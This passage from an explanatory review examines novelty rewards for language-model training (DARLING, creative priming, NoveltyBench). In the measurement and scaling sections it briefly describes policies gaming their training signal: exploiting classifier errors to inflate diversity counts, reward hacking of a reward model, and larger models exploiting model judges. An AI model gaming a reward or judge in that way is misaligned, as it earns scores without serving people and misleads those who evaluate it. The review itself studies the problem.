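More distinct answers also didn't reliably mean better writing. Rewarding new four-word sequences produced far fewer distinct answers than DARLING did, but it had the highest ArenaHard creative-writing score, at 71.9%. The margins of error are around three points, so the ranking could be due to chance. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that quality on these prompts comes from a wider range of ideas.

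The case is stronger in mathematics, where omitting the division barely changed GRPO's average scores and so can't explain DARLING's gains. Those gains were largest on the hardest test, which is consistent with the policy finding solutions it would otherwise have missed. But a hard test also leaves more room for improvement of any kind.

A novelty reward can also help without increasing exploration. Unlike plain GRPO, DARLING and ExTra still learn from groups in which every solution is correct. This gives them more training signal from the same problems, so it is unclear from better scores alone whether the improvement came from exploration or from the additional updates.

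Punjwani and Goldblum come closer to separating the two, because they give the novelty reward only to an explorer model and train a separate student on the explorer's correct solutions. With RND as the measure of novelty, the student averaged 48.9% on five mathematics tests, compared with 45.6% for ordinary DAPO training and 47.3% for DAPO with four times as many steps. These results support the idea that useful solutions found through exploration can improve another model.

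The benefit depends on how novelty is measured. When Punjwani and Goldblum instead rewarded distance from the 16 nearest solutions in a memory of 4,096 correct ones, the student averaged 47.4%, about the same as the longer DAPO run. A third measure, which rewards solutions in directions that past ones rarely covered, gave 48.1%.

Under DQO and R1-Zero-Div, entropy rose but reasoning did not improve, which is evidence against a simple version of the exploration argument. A narrower version could still be true, because entropy also rises when a model rewords the same solution. On this evidence, novelty probably helps some models find correct solutions to hard problems, but exploration is not a general explanation for better answers.

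### How far to trust the measurements

DARLING's reward and NoveltyBench use different classifiers, but both were trained on the same human labels. Their accuracies on 100 held-out pairs were 78% and 79%, and they may well make some of the same mistakes. A policy could then raise its distinct count by producing responses that both classifiers wrongly judge to be different. The Vendi scores in *Forty Shades of Blue* make it unlikely that such errors explain the whole gain, but they don't measure how much of it is real.

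Quality scores from model judges have a similar problem. In their chat experiments, Li and colleagues used a reward model for training and GPT-4o and Claude as judges for testing. If these models all give higher scores to elaborate or unusual wording, a policy can improve on every test without giving people better answers. Li and colleagues did not rely mainly on NoveltyBench's quality score because, they say, its reward model is vulnerable to reward hacking.

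Most comparisons also use very few training runs. Li and colleagues trained one model per method for their main chat results, and Hu and colleagues report no repeated runs for ExTra. Drawing 256 answers per problem reduces the noise when testing one model, but it doesn't show whether a second training run would give the same result. *DyJR* (2026), which compares methods that reuse earlier responses, warns that even its three runs per method give only a limited estimate of the variation.

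The tests also provide little evidence about repetition across prompts, because NoveltyBench compares only answers to the same prompt. A model could write ten different poems for every request and still use the same few images across requests. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, found this kind of repetition in 1.1 million poems by 16 open models. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and the Ministral models began 16.8% of theirs with "In twilight's hush".

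Matthews and Hamilton write that new training methods have so far had little effect on the problem, although they didn't test those methods themselves. The poems they studied show that repetition was still common in recent open models.

Most experiments with novelty rewards use open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, though DARLING's 70B model is the main exception. Larger models tended to have lower distinct counts, so they may have more to gain in variety. They may also find more convincing ways to exploit a judge, and results from small models can't show which effect would matter more.

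A higher distinct count isn't always an improvement. Zhang and colleagues point out that a user who asks which car to buy may want the same recommendation every time, whereas repeated rolls of an imaginary die should clearly vary. NoveltyBench doesn't measure how much variety people want, so it can't show which score is best for a chatbot.

### Use by leading laboratories

Li and colleagues developed DARLING at FAIR, Meta's research laboratory, with two universities, and Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI used a novelty reward to train red-teaming models. Li and colleagues applied their method to copies of Llama models that Meta had already released, and they describe no use of it in a Meta product. It is unclear whether any leading company has used a novelty reward to train a public chatbot.

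## Whether reinforcing novel outputs undermines novelty

Albalak and colleagues argue that rewarding a model for particular novel responses works against novelty. They call this the *creative paradox*:

1. Training makes a rewarded response more likely.
2. A response that recurs is no longer new.
3. So rewarding a novel response makes the model repeat it, and the repeats aren't novel.

The first premise is true of GRPO for any response with a positive advantage. The second is true if "new" means new to the model, as it does for Albalak and colleagues. If a policy is rewarded for suggesting "The Salt Ledger" as a name for a café, it will suggest that name more often, and the repeats will not be new.

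An update changes the probability of many responses at once, so reinforcing a novel output doesn't necessarily make the policy as a whole less novel. Rewarding the name "The Salt Ledger" might mainly make that name more likely, or it might make the policy more willing to pair unexpected words. In the second case, the policy could produce many names it has never produced before. The risk of repetition also depends on length. A three-word name can easily recur, but a single update won't make the policy write the same 300-word story again, although it may reuse the plot.

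Philosophers have debated a similar question about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the debate to Edward Young and Immanuel Kant, who held in the eighteenth century that nobody can learn genius by imitation. Berys Gaut replies that learning from examples is more than copying them. A child who learns to speak from other people picks up their vocabulary and grammar, then forms her own sentences.

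Albalak and colleagues accept that a model can learn general principles of this kind, but they object that ordinary training doesn't separate the principles from the examples, so it reinforces both. How much the examples matter is then an empirical question.

Some evidence suggests that what a model learns on one prompt carries over to others. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics, rewarding only correct final answers. A model trained with their method, GRPO, can't learn directly from a problem it has never solved. Yet on such problems the trained models gave fewer different answers than the untrained models did in the same number of samples. Training on the solved problems had narrowed the answers to the unsolved ones. This effect was harmful, but if narrowness can spread in this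 way, variety might too.

### A reward that shrinks with repetition

Reinforcing novel outputs undermines novelty most when the reward stays the same however often a response recurs, as it does with a frozen reference set. If the reference set grows during training, as the archive does in novelty search, a response's score falls as it becomes familiar, and training eventually stops reinforcing it.

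Song and colleagues tested a reward of this kind. They count how often the policy has given each final answer $a$ to a problem $x$ and add a bonus based on that count, $N(x,a)$:

$$b(x,a) = \min\left(1, \sqrt{\frac{1}{N(x,a)}}\right)$$

The bonus is 1 for an answer the policy has given once, 0.5 after four times and 0.1 after a hundred. Counting is practical here because the untrained models gave fewer than 50 different answers per problem on average, even over many samples. It would be less practical for a task such as naming a café, where the number of possible answers has no such limit.

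With the bonus, the models solved more training problems, but their test scores did not improve consistently. Song and colleagues suspect that the bonus led the models to revisit answers already shown to be wrong. In another version, they subtracted a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, the bonus raises an answer's reward until the model has given that answer four times and lowers it after that. They switched the bonus off whenever every answer in a group was correct, because training would otherwise have discouraged correct answers for having been given often. This version improved test performance.

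But a memory doesn't guarantee that the final model gives varied answers. Suppose a policy settles on the café name "The Salt Ledger", moves to a second name when the first stops getting a bonus, and then to a third. It suggests many names over the whole run but only one at any moment, so everyone who asks the finished model for a café name gets the latest one. Once the memory holds every name that the policy can easily find, the bonuses are close to zero and the quality reward narrows the policy again.

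*Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching* (2019), which studies agents trained to spread their visits over many situations, avoids this by using policies saved throughout training. The method picks one at random at the start of each attempt and follows it to the end. If 20 saved policies each always produced one café name, and all the names were different, ten requests would produce about eight different names on average, whereas the last policy alone would produce one. For a language model, this would mean storing and serving many copies of the network, including early ones that may be worse.

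Comparing responses with others in the same group is simpler. Two copies of a name in a group lower each other's score at any stage of training, so the reward for variety continues throughout. Consistent with this, Song and colleagues found that their memory bonus improved accuracy on a single try but did not guarantee varied answers from the trained model, while a penalty for repeating an answer within the current batch gave a better balance of accuracy and variety at test time. The two methods can also be used together.

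So the paradox doesn't rule out lasting variety from direct novelty rewards. It is a stronger objection to rewards that measure only deviation from a fixed set, and to expecting a finished model to keep producing new ideas. For example, a sibling reward can keep a model choosing evenly among fifty names, but after enough requests the model will have used all fifty.

### Creative priming

Albalak and colleagues propose rewarding a way of finding ideas instead of the ideas. In their method, *creative priming*, one model reads the user's prompt and writes a *primer*, a few sentences of advice on how to approach it. Another model then answers the prompt with the primer in its context. Training changes only the model that writes the primers.

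For each prompt, the priming model writes eight primers, and the response model gives eight answers to each. The reward for a primer is a product of six factors:

$$C \times D_{\text{own}} \times D_{\text{other}} \times J \times P_{\text{same}} \times P_{\text{diff}}$$

- $C$ is the average over the eight answers of quality times deviation, where deviation is the mean distance to eight stored answers from the untrained model.
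- $D_{\text{own}}$ is the average distance between the eight answers, and $D_{\text{other}}$ is their average distance from the answers to the other primers.
- $J$ is a language model's rating of the primer, which is higher if the primer suits the prompt and offers a way of thinking without dictating content.
- $P_{\text{same}}$ and $P_{\text{diff}}$ are the primer's average distances from other primers for the same prompt and for different prompts.

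Five of the six factors include a distance between texts, so the priming model also trains on novelty rewards, though they reinforce its primers instead of the answers. GRPO makes a rewarded primer more likely, just as it would a rewarded answer. This may not undermine novelty, because a primer doesn't have to be new to be useful. For example, "Ask what most people assume about this, and drop it" could lead to a fresh answer every time.

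This works only if primers contain methods and not ideas, but a primer in one of the paper's examples contains both. The prompt is about what a time traveller notices first in a new era. The primer suggests an object that shouldn't exist yet, such as "a hand-carved wooden tablet glowing with blue light". The response model then describes a hand-carved obsidian tablet with pulsing strands of metal. Most of the idea came from the primer, so rewarding that primer reinforces the idea as well as the method.

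### The comparison with direct rewards

Albalak and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to write primers for a frozen copy of itself. They compared this system with two copies of the model trained to answer directly. One used DARLING's reward, which is based on an equivalence classifier. The other used a reward they call Diversified GRPO (DGRPO), which multiplied each response's quality by its average embedding distance from its siblings. Each system gave 64 answers to each of 100 NoveltyBench prompts.

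The main measure counts only answers that are both good and novel. An answer must score above the untrained model's average quality on that prompt and be more than 0.2 in cosine distance from the nearest of 64 answers from the untrained model. The NoveltyBench classifier then counts how many different answers remain. All three trained systems in the table were also rewarded for deviation, and the table's deviation values are multiplied by 100.

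| System | Quality | Deviation | Distinct answers | Distinct, novel and good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, no primer | 90.5 | | 18.1 | |
| Untrained primer | 91.7 | 13.1 | 20.0 | 4.5 |
| DGRPO | 77.3 | 25.6 | 33.4 | 7.6 |
| DARLING | 88.4 | 24.7 | 28.1 | 16.4 |
| Trained primer | 85.7 | 25.0 | 45.3 | 22.8 |

Priming's lead over DARLING is larger than the margins of error, which are about three either way, but those margins cover variation between prompts and not between training runs. Priming leads because it gives a larger number of different answers. Its proportion of novel and good answers was not higher, since the filtered count is 50% of the full count for priming and 58% for DARLING.

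Albalak and colleagues chose this measure to match their own definition of a creative system, and the result could depend on the cut-offs. They also combined the results over all possible cut-offs for quality and deviation, and priming still came first, with 1,003 against 658 for DGRPO and 639 for DARLING. When they measured variety with the Vendi score instead of the classifier, priming's lead over DGRPO shrank to about 10%. Priming's first place is therefore fairly robust, but DARLING's second place and priming's threefold advantage over DGRPO are not.

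The quality score also overlaps with novelty, because the language model that judged quality rated every answer for surprise, along with clarity, completeness and other qualities. No people rated the answers.

Priming also gets variety from its primers. Each of its 64 answers follows a new one, so the response model receives 64 different prompts, while DARLING and DGRPO answer the same prompt 64 times. Varied primers alone can't explain the result, since the untrained priming model also wrote 64 primers and reached only 4.5. But the extra step adds computation to every answer, and part of the advantage may come from using two models in sequence, whether or not reinforcing novel outputs undermines novelty.

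### Whether the baselines were strong enough

The baselines are Albalak and colleagues' own runs. DGRPO is their adaptation of diversified DPO, which learns from pairs of responses, so no earlier work shows how well it should do. Its quality term may explain part of its poor showing. It passes the reward model's score $q$ through a curve that flattens out:

$$Q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(q+5)}}$$

A score of 0 gives $Q = 0.993$, and a score of 10 gives almost exactly 1. Once an answer scores a few points above −5, improving it further adds almost nothing to its reward under DGRPO, but making it less similar to the other answers can still increase the reward.

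Albalak and colleagues tried to restore quality by raising $Q$ to a higher power. Doubling the exponent left quality at 78.2, and they conclude that reweighting has little effect on the trade-off. But squaring 0.993 gives 0.987, so doubling the exponent would barely affect answers on the flat part of the curve. Moving the threshold up from −5 would have been a better test. Priming uses the same curve but can rely on a frozen response model, whose ability to write good answers doesn't deteriorate during training. This is an advantage, but it doesn't affect whether rewarded answers recur.

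DARLING trained for ten passes through the data, as in its original recipe, while the others trained for two. Without a deviation reward, it barely changed the number of distinct answers, which was 20.5, against 18.1 for the untrained model. This roughly agrees with Li and colleagues' result for an 8-billion-parameter model, so the run doesn't look obviously faulty. But DARLING multiplied novelty by the raw reward-model score, so any negative scores would have rewarded repetition more than novelty.

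The researchers also have a stake in the result. They work at Lila Sciences, a company trying to automate scientific research. The company's *What's a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026) describes Stanley's field, the search for an endless supply of interesting discoveries, as core infrastructure for that goal. The result would be more convincing if DARLING's developers, or anyone with no method of their own to promote, replicated it.

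### What happened with larger groups

In their most direct test of the paradox, Albalak and colleagues raised the number of answers DGRPO samples per prompt from 8 to 64 and kept the rest of the recipe fixed. They reasoned that if reinforcing successful answers limits creativity, then reinforcing more of them should not keep helping.

| Group size | Deviation | Quality | Average distance between answers | Distinct answers | Distinct, novel and good |
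|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25.6 | 77.3 | 34.0 | 33.4 | 7.6 |
| 16 | 26.9 | 74.7 | 33.8 | 33.9 | 7.9 |
| 32 | 28.0 | 81.5 | 31.6 | 35.8 | 15.3 |
| 64 | 33.5 | 69.1 | 28.6 | 24.5 | 9.7 |

Deviation rose at every step while the answers moved closer to one another, so the policy moved away from its old answers but converged on new ones, as the paradox predicts. On the main measure, however, the count doubled between 8 and 32, then fell at 64 to a level still above that at 8. The count also fell only in that last step, and there was apparently only one training run at each size.

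Over-optimising the distance would produce a similar pattern. A larger group gives a more precise estimate of which answers score above average, so the same number of updates can push the reward higher. If the reward has a fault, the policy exploits it further. The deviation term compares answers with a frozen set, so a policy can raise it by moving all its answers in the same direction. The sibling term should counteract this, but the product of the two terms can still rise if deviation has more weight than the designer intended.

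The set-up also makes the paradox unlikely in its literal form. DGRPO trained on each prompt only twice, and the test used different prompts, so an answer rewarded in training can't simply reappear as the answer to an unrelated question. The policy must have learned a more general tendency, such as one towards a particular style or subject, and applied it to the new prompts. Such a tendency can reduce variety, but through poor generalisation rather than the repetition of specific rewarded answers.

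DARLING's longer training is closer to the situation in the paradox, since each prompt came up ten times. Continued reinforcement reduced variety only without the deviation reward. Without it, the number of distinct answers rose from 19.3 after two passes to 26.5 after four, then fell to 20.5 after ten. With it, the count of distinct, novel and good answers rose from 1.2 after two passes to 14.7 after six and 16.4 after ten, with a small dip in between.

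Albalak and colleagues did not test priming with larger groups. If it also peaked and declined, the curve would be better evidence about optimising distances than about rewarding answers directly. Another useful test would be to run the training prompts again and count how often the rewarded answers recur.

### Short answers and long lists

The directly trained models picked up habits that show in the length and formatting of their answers. The untrained model's answers averaged 261 tokens. DGRPO's averaged 23 and had almost no formatting. DARLING's averaged 410, and 86% of them contained a list, up from 43% before training.

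DGRPO and DARLING both departed from the stored answers without necessarily producing a new idea. Asked for the coolest unsolved problem, DGRPO once answered "primes + even numbers = infinity," which scored 46 for deviation and 11 for quality. Asked to name one UFC fighter, both models named Khabib Nurmagomedov, and DARLING added a bulleted analysis of his psychology and legacy.

Priming changed style too. Its answers were about half as long as the untrained model's, its sentences were 62% longer, and only 8% of its answers contained a list. Albalak and colleagues say its style changed least because the frequencies of common words such as "the" and "of" stayed closest to the original. That supports their view that more of its deviation comes from content, but sentence length and formatting changed a good deal, so some of the deviation may be stylistic.

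### Using the primers with other models

A primer is ordinary text, so any model can read it. Albalak and colleagues gave the trained primers to four commercial models that had not been used in the training. They also tried *verbalized sampling*, which prompts a model to list several answers at once, give a probability for each, and include unlikely ones. Each model produced 64 answers per prompt with each method.

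| Model | Distinct, no primer | Distinct, primer | Novel and good, verbalized sampling | Novel and good, primer | Novel and good, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8 | 28.5 | 10.1 | 16.8 | 32.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.8 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 10.4 | 32.5 |
| GPT-5-nano | 6.0 | 26.8 | 6.3 | 17.9 | 25.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.5 | 32.3 | 7.6 | 21.9 | 29.9 |

The last three columns count distinct answers that are novel and good compared with the same model's usual answers, so they don't show which model is most creative. The primers greatly increased variety for all four models, and quality rose slightly. This is the paper's most useful practical result, because developers can use primers with a model whose weights they can't change.

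The primers' transfer to commercial models is weaker evidence for the theory, because a primer that contains an idea would transfer just as easily as one that contains a method. Albalak and colleagues also didn't test those models with untrained primers, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from training.

Another experiment counts against a strong version of the paradox. Albalak and colleagues used the DGRPO and DARLING models to write primers for the original Qwen model, although neither had been trained to do this. The Vendi score of the answers that passed both tests was 1.48 with an untrained primer, 2.79 with DGRPO's primers and 3.22 with DARLING's, compared with 4.70 for the model trained to write primers. DARLING's primers also led to a higher score than its own direct answers (2.60). Direct rewards that reinforced only particular answers would not have made these models better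 at writing primers for another model, so the models seem to have learned something general about being different, even if training for priming teaches it better.

### Staying new over time

None of these comparisons measures how long a system can keep producing new ideas. The reference set is fixed, so an idea that priming produces for the hundredth time still counts as far from the untrained model's answers. Only repeats among the 64 answers lower the count. Albalak and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that future work compare each answer with the system's full history. Such a test could show whether a trained primer still produces new answers after thousands of requests or keeps returning to the same ones.

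A frozen response model also limits what priming can find, since a primer can't add knowledge or skill that the model lacks, but the model may still have a lot to draw on. Matthews and Hamilton studied poems by language models and found that the most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up 31% to 50% of the rhymes a model used, but that every model could rhyme at least 3,794 different words. They drew out this range with about 70,000 different prompts covering 15 forms of poem and 248 subjects.

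A system can also keep a record of earlier outputs without training on them. Lila Sciences describes software that records the ideas a language model has already suggested and prompts the model for different ones. The model's weights don't change, so a successful idea doesn't become more likely to recur. But every request has to include the list, which is easy in one long research project and harder across thousands of separate conversations.
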